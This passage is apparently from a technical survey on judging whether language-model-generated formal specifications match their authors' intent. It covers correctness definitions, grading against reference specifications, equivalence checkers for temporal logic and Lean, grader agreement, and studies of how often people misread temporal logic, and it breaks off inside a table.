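# Judging whether formal specifications written by language models are correct when only human experts can tell

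## What makes a formal specification correct, and why no program can decide it

A formal specification describes what a system must do in a language with an exact mathematical meaning. Software can therefore work with it directly. For example, a program verifier can try to prove that a piece of code meets the specification on every possible input. Writing specifications by hand takes time and training, so researchers increasingly use large language models to produce them from ordinary prose. This automatic translation from informal text into a formal language is called *autoformalization*.

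Such a translation can be grammatical, consistent and provably true of some program, yet still describe something other than what the author of the prose wanted. The set of behaviours the author wants is the *intent*, and only the author knows it in full. Generated specifications are hard to judge mostly for this reason.

### Four kinds of specification

A *state machine* responds to each input with an output and a move to a next state. In a deterministic Mealy machine, the current state and the input together settle both. Nguena Timo, Rodriguez and Avellaneda (2026), in *Designing FSMs Specifications from Requirements with GPT 4.0*, asked the model GPT-4o to rebuild such machines from English sentences. One of their machines has four states and starts in s1:

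| State | On input a | On input b |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | output 0, stay in s1 | output 0, go to s2 |
| s2 | output 0, go to s3 | output 0, stay in s2 |
| s3 | output 0, stay in s3 | output 0, go to s4 |
| s4 | output 1, go to s1 | output 0, stay in s4 |

The inputs b, a, b, a produce the outputs 0, 0, 0, 1. A sequence of inputs together with its outputs is a *trace*. Working through the table shows that the machine outputs 1 every second time an a directly follows a b, and 0 otherwise.

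A *temporal-logic formula* constrains the order of events without laying out any states. In linear temporal logic, `G(request → F grant)` means that at every moment (G), if there is a request, a grant comes then or later (F). The formula sets no limit on the wait, and a single grant can satisfy it for ten earlier requests. Someone who wrote "every request gets a grant" may or may not have intended to allow long waits or shared grants.

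A program contract consists of a *precondition*, which the inputs must meet, and a *postcondition*, which relates the output to the inputs. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 programming tasks, includes a specification for a function that removes the element at position k from an array. The precondition requires k to be smaller than the array's length. The postcondition requires the result to be one element shorter than the original, to match it before position k, and to hold the later elements shifted one place to the left. For the array [1,2,3,4,5] and k = 2, counting from zero, the postcondition accepts [1,2,4,5]. It rejects [1,2,4] because it is too short, and [2,2,4,5] and [1,2,4,4] because each contains a wrong element.

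The last kind is a *Lean statement*. Lean is a language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs that a computer can check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, contains an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem which, with the letters changed, runs:

`∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n`

This statement of Fermat's theorem is false, although it looks right and Lean compiles it. Lean's natural numbers ℕ include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but the theorem concerns only positive numbers.

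### Verification and validation

*Verification* means checking whether code meets its specification, or whether a proof establishes its stated theorem. *Validation* means checking whether the specification or the theorem statement matches the intent. Machines have become extremely good at verification, but a successful verification can leave the question of validation entirely open.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a program that sorts a list, where the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list passes, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. No verifier could detect this omission, because a verifier takes only the code and the specification as input, and neither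 contains the original request. Amster and colleagues collected 182 deliberately defective contracts and descriptions for the programming language Dafny, and all of them pass verification.

The largest recent example is Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a Lean library of 17 million lines, which he made public on November 20, 2026. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day later, certified the proof on four grounds. Machines checked the first three. Dozens of people compiled the library, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is identical to the one defined in Mathlib (Lean's shared mathematics library), and several proof checkers accepted the exported proof. The fourth was that Mathlib's definition really expresses the Riemann hypothesis, and for this the community relied on specialists in Lean and number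 theory who had read the definition carefully. *Did you prove it?*, the community's guidelines for people who announce Lean proofs, says that if a theorem is not already stated in Mathlib, a Lean expert has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim. This is necessary because anyone can write down a complicated statement and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`.

Reading the statement is sometimes a large job. The company Axiom announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to the Xena post, the definitions behind the statement run to about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and the post's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on that list. The author considers the existence of the proof by far the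 strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is some evidence, because many slips, like the one with zero above, make a statement false and therefore impossible to prove. It gives less protection against a slip that makes the statement easier to prove. The same post counts around 38 results, out of 290 that OpenAI published with Lean code, where the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

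### Correctness as the equality of two sets

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, give a definition of correctness that covers most of these cases. Let A be the set of behaviours that the specification admits, and let I be the set that the author intends. The specification is correct when A = I. Equality can fail in two ways:

- A specification is *too strict* if it rejects some intended behaviour, so that some member of I lies outside A.
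- A specification is *too weak* if it admits some unintended behaviour, so that some member of A lies outside I.

A specification that is neither is *faithful*. For a contract, a behaviour is an input paired with an output; for a state machine, it is a trace; and for a temporal formula, it is an infinite sequence of events.

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test environment for contracts in the Rust verifier Verus, includes four faulty specifications for the task of finding the first position of a value in a sorted array, or returning -1 if the value is absent. Two are too strict. One has a precondition that requires the array to be strictly increasing, which excludes valid arrays with repeated values, and the other has a postcondition that rules out the answer -1. The remaining two are too weak, since one has a precondition that checks only the array's length and so allows unsorted arrays, and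 the other has a postcondition that accepts any matching position, even if it is not the first.

One mistake can also produce both faults. Amster and colleagues describe a contract that should specify removing the front element of an array but, because of a wrong index, specifies removing the last. For [1,2,3], it rejects the intended result, [2,3], and admits [1,2]. This always happens with deterministic state machines that respond to every input, because they give exactly one output sequence for each input sequence, so a machine that gives a wrong output excludes the right one.

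The definition fits theorem statements less well. A statement like Fermat's Last Theorem has no inputs and outputs, and logical equivalence is a poor substitute for A = I because any two provable statements are equivalent. A mathematician wants the formal statement to make the same claim as the informal one, and whether it does is a judgement about meaning. The two kinds of error still have rough counterparts, since a formal statement can be too strong, like the misstated Fermat, or too weak, like a corollary that a Lean file proves in place of the main theorem.

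### Why the text does not settle the intent

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses an ambiguous request, "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." The user may want to keep one copy of each number, so that [1,2,3,2,4] becomes [1,2,3,4], or to drop every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1,3,4]. Lahiri notes that a typical language model writes code that keeps one copy.

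No program can compute the intended set from the text alone, because two people can type the same request and want different results. If one wants [1,2,3,4] and the other wants [1,3,4], the program receives the same input from both, returns the same set to both, and is wrong for at least one of them. A more capable model would have the same problem, because the text doesn't specify which result the person wants.

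A formal postcondition can separate the two readings. Lahiri's version for the person who wants [1,3,4] requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input to appear in the result. This correctly rejects [1,2,3,4], but it also accepts [4,3,1] and [1,1,3,4], since neither condition restricts order or repeats in the result. If the person making the request cares about order or repeats, the postcondition is too weak. Requiring ascending order would exclude [4,3,1], but it would be too strict for someone who wants to keep the original order, because it would reject [4,1] as the answer for [4,2,1,2]. Which specification is faithful depends on what the person wants, and the request does not include that information.

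In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) model a user's intent as the set of all programs the user would accept. They observe that nobody can directly test whether a program belongs to this set. The set may also be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can sort acceptable programs from unacceptable ones. They give an example from Ansible, a language for configuring remote computers from a central controller. "Copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" could mean a copy within the remote machine, from the controller to the remote machine, or from the remote machine to the controller. They meant the first, but all six language models they tried wrote code that copies from the controller, so the models' agreement was not a reliable sign of correctness.

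Comparing A with I is sometimes easy once both are available. For two state machines, Nguena Timo and colleagues run both on the same inputs and search for a point where the outputs differ, which takes time proportional to the size of the combined machine. Specifications in richer languages are harder to compare, and for some languages no algorithm can settle every comparison. But even the easy comparison requires writing I down faithfully, which is the original problem.

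An *oracle* is whatever decides whether a specification, or one behaviour of it, is correct. Lahiri concludes that specifications have no oracle other than the user, and Councilman and colleagues describe this as a property of the problem, not a design choice in their system. The conclusion seems right, but it rules out only a program that is guaranteed to give the right verdict from the text. A program could still guess well, and nearly every reader would understand many requests the same way.

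It also assumes that the author has a complete intent, which is doubtful in edge cases. Dai and colleagues discuss a programming exercise about checking whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word. The description does not cover the case where the word to be rotated is empty. The benchmark's answer is yes, but no is also a reasonable reading, and a person who wrote such a description might never have considered this case. The oracle then has to make a decision instead of reporting the author's.

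In practice, the person who knows the intent may be unable to read the specification. Councilman and colleagues give the example of the Python package numpy, which Debian calls `python3-numpy`. A user who wants numpy installed could easily approve a specification with the wrong package name. The researchers therefore propose a formal language close to English, in which the user confirms "numpy" and a trusted knowledge base supplies the Debian name. Conversely, an expert in formal methods can read the specification without knowing what its author had in mind. This hardly matters for the Riemann hypothesis, because its meaning is public and any number theorist can judge whether a specification captures it. For a company's internal software, that judgment may take two people, or one person with both kinds of knowledge.

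### Two opposite meanings of "sound" and "complete"

Published work often uses "sound" and "complete" rather than words like "strict" and "weak", but different papers give the two terms opposite meanings. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it rejects no valid behaviour, and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. Dai and colleagues call a specification complete if it admits every intended behaviour, and sound if every behaviour it admits is intended. The sorting contract that an empty list satisfies is therefore sound and incomplete by Lahiri's definitions, and complete and unsound by those of Dai and colleagues.

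Both usages of "sound" have precedents. In program analysis, a sound description covers everything the program can do, while in logic, a sound system derives only truths. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which deals with repairs to real software, follows Lahiri's usage. So does *SpecRL* (2026), a method for training models to write Dafny contracts, although it compares the contract with what an existing program does rather than with intent. *Verus-SpecGym* follows Dai and colleagues' usage, as does *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which compares each generated Verus contract with a reference contract for the same task.

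Papers that classify postcondition errors the same way can still classify precondition errors differently. In the earlier search example, the precondition wrongly requires a strictly increasing array. *Verus-SpecGym* calls this specification incomplete because the precondition rejects a valid input. Under the definitions of Wang and colleagues, the same error makes the contract unsound. They treat a contract as accepting any output for inputs outside its precondition, which here include arrays with repeated values.

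The plain terms avoid this confusion, so the rest of the discussion uses them. A behaviour counts as admitted only if its input meets the precondition and its output meets the postcondition, so the narrow precondition is too strict. "Faithful" can also mislead, because *SWE-Proof* calls a specification faithful if it covers all the functions relevant to a repair, even if it describes some of them incorrectly.

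### Substitutes for the author, and where their authority comes from

Asking the author or an expert about every specification is slow and expensive, so researchers use substitutes. A *proxy oracle* is an automatic check used instead of human judgment, such as a set of tests, a prover, or a *language-model judge*, a language model that assesses whether the formal text matches its informal source. A *simulated expert* is a program or model that answers questions in place of a human expert, often from a hidden answer key.

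*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) offers a useful way to think about such substitutes. It reviews 83 studies in which a language model writes or acts as a test oracle, which decides whether a program's output is correct. For each study, it separates the mechanism that delivers the verdict from the source of the verdict's authority, which is whatever one would cite if someone challenged it. Suppose a function reports that 1900 was not a leap year. A tester might defend a "pass" by citing the written rule for leap years, a second implementation, a person's decision, or only what a language model learned in training. The mechanism could be the same in several of these cases.

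In 35 of the 83 studies the authority is mainly a written description of the intended behaviour. In 17 it is the existing code or its tests, and in another 17 it is the model's own knowledge. People supply it in seven studies, a separate implementation in five, and an earlier version of the program in two. A bare majority of the studies, 42, reach their verdicts without any specification, though Mughal and Bilal acknowledge that a handful of missed studies could reverse that majority. They argue that the source of authority limits how far one should trust a verdict. The argument is persuasive, but it is conceptual, and they did not test it against measured error rates. The label "language model as judge" alone gives no reason to trust a verdict, because it describes a mechanism and the authority behind it varies. Of the 22 studies that use this mechanism, nine rely on the model's own knowledge,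 eight on a written description, and five on something else.

The studies in the review judge programs, most often against a written description. That description is much less helpful for judging the specification itself, because it is the ambiguous text that caused the problem. Researchers often use a *reference specification* instead, which experts have written or approved as the correct answer. A prover may compare the two specifications, but the verdict still depends on the experts' judgment, and any mistake they made carries over into it. Test suites, which Lahiri proposes as a partial measure of specification quality, likewise depend on whoever decided the expected outputs. Dai and colleagues have a model translate the same text into two differently built formal languages and accept a result if a solver proves the translations equivalent. The proof is rigorous, but the method still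 relies on the model's reading of the text.

To get around the missing intent, Nguena Timo and colleagues generate a random state machine, produce an English description from it, and give only the description to GPT-4o. The hidden machine then serves as a simulated expert whose answers are correct by construction. However, the description states each transition in its own sentence, so it has none of the ambiguity of a request like "remove duplicates".

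Any of these substitutes can pass an unfaithful specification (a *false acceptance*) or reject a faithful one (a *false rejection*). Mughal and Bilal found 38 studies that report generated test oracles too loose to catch the faults they should, and 11 that report oracles so strict that they reject correct behaviour. They caution that how often researchers report a failure may differ from how often it occurs. An oracle that is too loose is also easier to overlook, because it produces no failed test to investigate.

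## How experts grade a generated specification against a reference

Experts often grade a generated specification by writing a reference specification from the same description and comparing the two, either part by part or by behaviour. The same specification can get very different grades under the two methods.

### Counting matched parts

For a state machine, the grader lists the states and transitions of both machines and pairs those that play the same role. A generated part with a counterpart in the reference is a true positive (TP), and a generated part without one is a false positive (FP). A reference part that the model left out is a false negative (FN). The counts give three scores:

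- *Precision*, P = TP / (TP + FP), is the share of generated parts that are right.
- *Recall*, R = TP / (TP + FN), is the share of reference parts that the model found.
- *F1* = 2PR / (P + R) combines the two and is low if either is low.

*Generating Software Architecture Description from Source Code using Reverse Engineering* (2025) describes a small case in which a generated diagram has 7 transitions, the reference has 6, and 5 match. That gives 5 true positives, 2 false positives and 1 false negative, so precision is 5/7 (0.71), recall is 5/6 (0.83) and F1 is 10/13 (0.77).

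Low precision means that the model added parts that are not in the reference, and low recall means that it omitted some that are. Neither score shows whether the machine is too strict or too weak. For example, a model that omits the condition on a transition lowers its recall and makes the machine too weak, because the transition can happen when it should not.

### Eight state machines from a university course

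Abdulkarim, Boyd and colleagues at McGill University (2026) applied this method to UML, a standard diagram language in software engineering, in *Structure- and Event-Driven Frameworks for State Machine Modeling with Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight problems from an undergraduate modelling course, whose subjects included a printer, a dishwasher and a chess clock. Modelling experts had drawn a reference solution for each problem.

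UML state machines have more kinds of parts than Mealy machines, and the researchers scored seven kinds: states, transitions, guards (conditions on a transition), actions (what the system does during a transition), hierarchical states (which contain other states), parallel regions (which are active at the same time) and history states (which record where the system left off).

Graders accepted a part under a different name if it served the same purpose. They were stricter about parts that depend on other parts. If a state had no counterpart in the reference, they marked any transition attached to it as wrong, along with the transition's guard and action. Abdulkarim and colleagues reason that such parts have little value when the state they depend on is wrong. A single wrong state can therefore lower a model's score by many points.

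The table shows F1 scores. In the hybrid method, the model drafts a whole machine, then works through it again one kind of part at a time.

| Part | Number in the eight references | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one prompt | GPT-4o, one prompt | GPT-4o, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 77 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Transitions | 166 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Guards | 44 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Actions | 67 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
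| Hierarchical states | 20 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Parallel regions | 11 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| History states | 8 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| All parts | 393 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

With one prompt, both models omitted more than they invented. Claude had an overall precision of 0.79 and recall of 0.64, while GPT-4o had 0.71 and 0.45. The strict rule cannot fully explain GPT-4o's score of zero for actions, because the model found about half of the transitions.

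The scores are averages over problems, so the printer problem, with 3 actions, affects the actions row as much as a problem with 24. The history row is based on very little evidence, because each reference contains exactly one history state.

A more serious weakness is that a single author graded all the outputs of a given approach. If different authors graded the one-prompt and hybrid outputs, some of GPT-4o's improvement from 0.54 to 0.66 could come from a more lenient grader. The researchers agreed on guidelines to limit this bias, but they did not report how often two graders would agree. The graders could also tell the approaches apart, because the one-prompt machines were in a programming notation and the others in tables.

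Both models date from 2024, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *RealEmbedBench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Gemini-Pro 3.1, on embedded software tasks, with 80 samples for state machines. They conclude that the models were reasonably good at describing state machines but clearly worse at turning them into code. Their samples and scoring differ from McGill's, so comparing the two sets of results does not measure progress.

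### Scoring 5G protocols by the overlap of words

Larger references take far more work. *Automated Extraction of Protocol State Machines from 3GPP Specifications with Domain-Informed Prompts* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes SpecGPT, which extracts state machines from the official 5G standards by majority vote among five language models. The standards contain only prose, so domain experts spent over 210 person-hours writing reference state machines for three protocols. The reference for NAS, which handles signalling between a phone and the core network, has 18 states and 179 transitions.

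The researchers replaced the grader's judgement with a fixed rule. A transition counts as correct if both of its states match the reference exactly and its condition and action each overlap the reference text by at least 75%. The overlap is the number of shared words divided by the length of the shorter text. By this rule, SpecGPT's F1 for transitions was 91% on NAS, 88% on PFCP and 69% on NGAP, which the researchers describe as more complex and partly ambiguous. On NAS, the individual models scored between 69% and 85%.

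Dividing by the shorter text makes the rule lenient. Suppose the reference condition is "the timer expires and no response has arrived" and the model writes only "the timer expires". All three of the model's words appear in the reference, so the overlap is 100%, but the generated machine would change state even if a response had arrived. Zhang and colleagues first used the 75% threshold to combine the models' answers, and chose it because it performed best in their own evaluation. That choice probably also inflates the scores somewhat.

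The number of transitions tested is also uncertain. The experts recorded 179 for NAS, but every NAS recall figure equals a whole number divided by 94 (85/94 for SpecGPT), and none fits a total of 179. The scoring therefore seems to have covered only about half of the recorded transitions.

### When a wrong machine outscores a right one

An expert who grades by matching parts assumes that a correct specification has the same parts as the reference. Abdulkarim and colleagues acknowledge that several designs can describe the same behaviour, but their rules allow mainly for differences in naming, and a correct state machine can also have a different number of states from the reference.

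The four-state machine from the previous section, which outputs 1 every second time an a directly follows a b, illustrates the problem. Suppose one model adds a fifth state, s5, that behaves exactly like s1, and sends the machine there after it outputs 1. Its outputs match the reference's for every sequence of inputs, so the machine is faithful. But s5 has no counterpart in the reference, so the three transitions into or out of it count as wrong, and the original transition from s4 to s1 counts as missing. Now suppose another model copies the reference exactly, except that it writes output 0 where s4 should output 1, so its machine never outputs 1.

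| Generated machine | Behaviour | Matching transitions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the extra state s5 | Always correct | 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| With one wrong output | Never outputs 1 | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The useless machine gets the higher score. A careful grader might notice that s5 duplicates s1, but such a duplicate is much harder to see in a machine with fifty states.

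Comparing behaviour avoids the problem. In *LLM-FSM*, Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026) asked models to write hardware designs for 1,000 state machines with 4 to 59 states. They ran each design and its reference on the same inputs and compared the outputs at every clock cycle. They chose inputs that trigger every transition in the reference at least once, and added some random inputs. Even the strongest models they tested became much less accurate as the machines grew.

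Tests like these can still miss an error, because a transition to the wrong state may produce a wrong output only several steps later. When Wu and colleagues built the benchmark, they used a stricter check to confirm that each English description preserved its machine's behaviour. They had a model rebuild the machine from the description, and a solver then searched for any input sequence on which the two machines differed.

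Behavioural comparison requires machines that software can run, with the same names for inputs and outputs, so it does not work for diagrams whose guards are loose English phrases. It also gives no partial credit, so a machine with one wrong output fails just as a completely wrong one does, even though an engineer could fix the first in a minute. Only equivalence shows that a draft is right, but F1 is more useful for estimating how much repair it needs.

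### Fair scoring for temporal formulas

Software can also compare temporal-logic formulas by meaning. In *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash, on translating English into linear temporal logic. They used NuSMV, a program that checks temporal formulas, to test whether the reference implies each generated formula and whether the generated formula implies the reference. If both hold, the formulas are equivalent. If only the first holds, the generated formula is too weak, and if only the second holds, it is too strict.

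On average, 24.4% of the formulas were equivalent to the reference, but only 18.7% had the same structure. If both averages cover the same formulas, a grader who compared structure would have rejected more than a fifth of the correct ones. For example, the reference formula for "No more than one thread can have the lock" means that threads 1 and 2 do not both hold it. A model may instead write a longer but equivalent formula that lists the allowed cases (neither thread holds it, only the first does, or only the second does).

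Checking implication in both directions also shows how the other formulas fail. The reference implied 34.5% of the generated formulas, and 31.5% of them implied the reference. After subtracting the equivalent ones, about 10% were weaker than the reference and 7% were stricter. By Danso and colleagues' definitions, this gap indicates a slight tendency to under-specify, though they interpret it as a tendency to over-specify.

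The average hides large differences between set-ups. The strongest models exceeded 61% when they wrote formulas as Python objects instead of text.

Danso and colleagues' main concern about fairness is that a model's formula and the reference may use different vocabulary. A temporal formula is built from propositions, such as "the door is locked", and a checker cannot compare two formulas that use different ones. Models can also divide a sentence into propositions differently from the reference. For "Mary will not join the team and will not play the flute", the reference has two propositions, but several models treated the whole sentence as one. The researchers therefore recommend that translation systems accept a fixed list of phrases and their propositions as input. They also recommend keeping test data private so that models cannot learn the answers in training.

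The score also depends on how graders treat formulas that the checker cannot process. Danso and colleagues reported these separately and left them out of the accuracy figures. In a test on 56 security requirements, their best result was 59.4% equivalent, which fits 19 correct formulas out of 32. If the other 24 were the excluded ones, counting them as failures would lower the result to 34%. The lower figure would matter more to someone who needs a working formula for every requirement.

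### Proof in both directions for Lean statements

For Lean statements, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*, introduced a method called BEq, short for bidirectional extended definitional equivalence. To compare two statements P and Q, it works as follows:

1. Assume P, by putting a placeholder where its proof would be.
2. Try to prove Q with Lean's automatic search. If that fails, ask a language model for short proofs that use only eleven permitted commands.
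3. Accept this direction only if a successful proof uses P.
4. Swap P and Q and repeat. The statements count as equivalent only if both directions succeed.

One of their examples is the theorem that every finite group with an even number of elements has a non-identity element that is its own inverse. In one version, the hypothesis is that the number of elements is even, and in the other, it is that this number leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2. One version follows from the other by a two-line proof.

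To test BEq, experts discussed and labelled 200 pairs of statements, and judged 70 pairs equivalent. BEq accepted 51 of the 70 and none of the other 130, which gives a precision of 100% and a recall of 73%. Liu and colleagues attribute the 19 false rejections partly to the rigidity of formal systems and partly to the language model's failure to find a suitable proof.

A failed search therefore does not show that two statements differ; that requires a proof. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker with three verdicts: equivalent, inequivalent and inconclusive. It reports "inequivalent" only if it rules out every permitted way of matching the two statements, and "inconclusive" if the search is unresolved.

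The distinction can greatly change the accuracy a paper reports. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) replaced BEq's language model with a fixed sequence of proof commands and called the result BEq+. On their set of 3,752 labelled pairs, it had a precision of 98% and a recall of 48%. Human graders judged 31.0% of GPT-4o's translations of undergraduate mathematics correct, while BEq+ accepted only 18.5%. With a better method of choosing among the model's attempts, the two figures rose to 45.1% and 23.4%. BEq+ still ranked systems much as the human graders did, with a correlation of 0.97 across 65 combinations of model and method. It is therefore a good way to compare systems, even though it gives a poor estimate of how often each one is right.

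BEq and BEq+ restrict the permitted proofs because unrestricted equivalence is far too generous. Yu and colleagues point out that "1 + 1 = 2" is logically equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem, now that Lean has proofs of both, since each proof can ignore the assumption. The restrictions help only partly. BEq+ accepted at least 94% of the pairs that Yu and colleagues built from unrelated but logically equivalent statements. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that BEq+ accepted 54 of 100 non-equivalent pairs assembled as a challenge, but only 10 of 934 among ordinary model outputs. The risk for ordinary outputs is therefore small with BEq+'s limited search, but stronger provers will find more equivalences between statements that differ in meaning.

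Li and colleagues instead allow only four kinds of step in a proof, regardless of who or what finds it. These include rearranging the logic and rewriting with an equation from Lean's library, and a program checks every proof. When a language model wrote the proofs, the program accepted proofs for 81% of the 407 equivalent pairs and none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs. Without this check, the model proved both directions for about two in five of the non-equivalent pairs under two of the four prompts.

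A yes-or-no verdict also hides near misses. *AIProver* (2026), a system for formalizing research mathematics, records the two directions separately and gives half credit if only one succeeds.

All these methods inherit any mistake in the reference, so a candidate that corrects an expert's mistake fails.

### Running a grading panel

Every score above depends on human labels, including the precision of the automatic checks. When Li and colleagues reviewed the labels for their test set, the number of pairs labeled equivalent fell from 471 to 369. This raised their program's measured recall from 51% to 66%, although the program accepted the same 242 pairs both times.

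In a sound panel, the graders agree in writing on what counts as a match before they see any results. They work *blind*, without knowing which model or method produced a specification, which usually requires converting all outputs to one notation first. Several graders judge each specification, and the organizers either assign graders at random or have everyone grade everything, so that no method's results depend on one person's standards. The graders record their verdicts separately before discussing them.

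With three graders, the majority verdict becomes the label. If each grader is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. The gain is smaller if the graders tend to make the same mistakes, which is likely when they share a background or when the notation is commonly misread in a particular way.

The panel should also report how often its members agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because two graders who pass nearly everything will agree often by chance. *Cohen's kappa*, a standard measure for two graders, corrects for this:

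κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the observed share of agreements, and pₑ is the share to expect if each grader gave out the same proportion of passes and fails at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose that graders A and B judge 100 specifications:

| | B: faithful | B: unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| A: faithful | 70 | 10 |
| A: unfaithful | 10 | 10 |

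They agree on 80 of the 100, so p₀ = 0.80. Each calls 80% of the specifications faithful, so by chance both would say "faithful" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and "unfaithful" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. That makes pₑ = 0.68 and κ = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375, which is fairly low given 80% agreement. It is low because, of the 30 specifications in the table that at least one grader called unfaithful, both graders called only 10 unfaithful.

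Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If the graders had agreed on 40 faithful and 40 unfaithful specifications and disagreed on the other 20, with each grader calling 10 of those faithful, p₀ would still be 0.80, but pₑ would be 0.50 and κ would be 0.60. Researchers should therefore publish the whole table along with kappa. With three or more graders, they can calculate kappa for each pair or use a related measure such as Fleiss' kappa.

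High agreement does not make the labels correct. If two graders forget that Lean's natural numbers include zero, they will both accept a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because it allows zero, and this will count as agreement when kappa is computed.

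## How often experts are wrong about specifications

Few researchers have measured how often people misread formal specifications. For *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that describe temporal logic as easy for people to interpret. None of the 25 they found had tested this on anyone other than its own authors, so they ran an experiment.

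### Judging whether a robot will always win

The experiment used signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time limits and numerical measurements to temporal logic. In STL, `F[0,20] (at flag)` means the robot is at the flag at some point from step 0 to step 20, and `G[0,20] (at flag)` means it is there the whole time.

The specifications constrained a blue robot playing capture the flag on a grid. To win, the robot had to reach the flag and bring it home while avoiding any red robots, which never moved. Each of the 62 participants judged 30 cases from a pool of 60. A case consisted of a starting position and a specification, and there were three possible answers:

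- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses.

Half of the specifications in the pool were valid. Participants saw some as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They first worked through a tutorial and practice questions, and they earned more for each correct answer.

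Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would score about 33%, and answering "valid" every time about 50%. The format made no significant difference, even though the English version translated all the symbols, so unfamiliar symbols cannot fully explain the errors. Siu told MIT News (2023) that the specifications were equivalent to no more than a paragraph of text, much less than in any real system.

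Participants who knew more about formal methods did better, but the rank correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 who rated their familiarity at 4 or 5 out of 5 were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

Participants also tended to approve specifications. They were right more often than wrong about valid ones, and wrong more often than right about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop looking once they find one winning plan. To see how this could happen, suppose that the robot starts at home, there are no red robots, and the specification is:

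`F[0,20] (at flag) ∧ F[0,40] (at home)`

The robot could go to the flag and stay there, because it is already at home at step 0, which satisfies the second part. A reader may instead picture the robot fetching the flag and returning, which also satisfies both parts. `F[0,20] (at flag ∧ F[0,20] (at home))` rules out staying at the flag because it requires the robot to be at home after reaching it.

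### Requiring people to draw examples

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve on this result by having some people work through examples before answering. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications for a similar game as valid or invalid. A control group answered without drawing anything. A second group first had to draw robot paths that satisfied the specification, either three winning paths to answer "valid" or one losing path to answer "invalid". A third group did the same, but software rejected any path that broke the specification.

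| Group | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 13 points | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths | 66% | 16 points | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths with feedback | 67% | 16 points | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the groups did not differ significantly. Each group had only about 15 people after the researchers excluded eight who gave up, so the study could easily have missed a real ten-point improvement. Still, drawing paths took nearly twice as long and had no large benefit.

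The rise from 45% to 65% between the two experiments does not show that people got better at the task. The second experiment offered two answers instead of three, so random guessing would score 50%, and the game and the specifications had also changed.

The follow-up did not reproduce the tendency to approve specifications, since participants were about equally accurate on valid and invalid ones. But Siu and colleagues report the same bias in an older study of the specification language Z and in their reanalysis of data on linear temporal logic. The bias is probably real, but its size seems to depend on the task. Familiarity with formal methods made no significant difference in the follow-up either, though only seven participants rated their familiarity above 3 out of 5.

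Without feedback, 34% of the paths people drew broke the specification. People who wrongly approved an invalid specification were more likely than those who correctly rejected it to have drawn paths that satisfied it. Understanding individual paths was therefore not enough to judge validity, because a specification that allows three winning paths can also allow a losing one. Some people correctly answered "invalid" for the wrong reason, relying on a losing path that the specification forbids.

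One participant used a more promising strategy of imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, then checking whether the specification would stop it.

### Three common misreadings of temporal logic

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied which parts of linear temporal logic people misunderstand. They tested 57 students, then 29 researchers who had used the logic before, and then 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud. Most questions concerned a panel of coloured lights. Besides F and G, the formulas below use `X p`, which means that p holds at the next step, and `p U q`, which means that p holds until q does.

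| Formula | Common misreading | Actual meaning |
|---|---|---|
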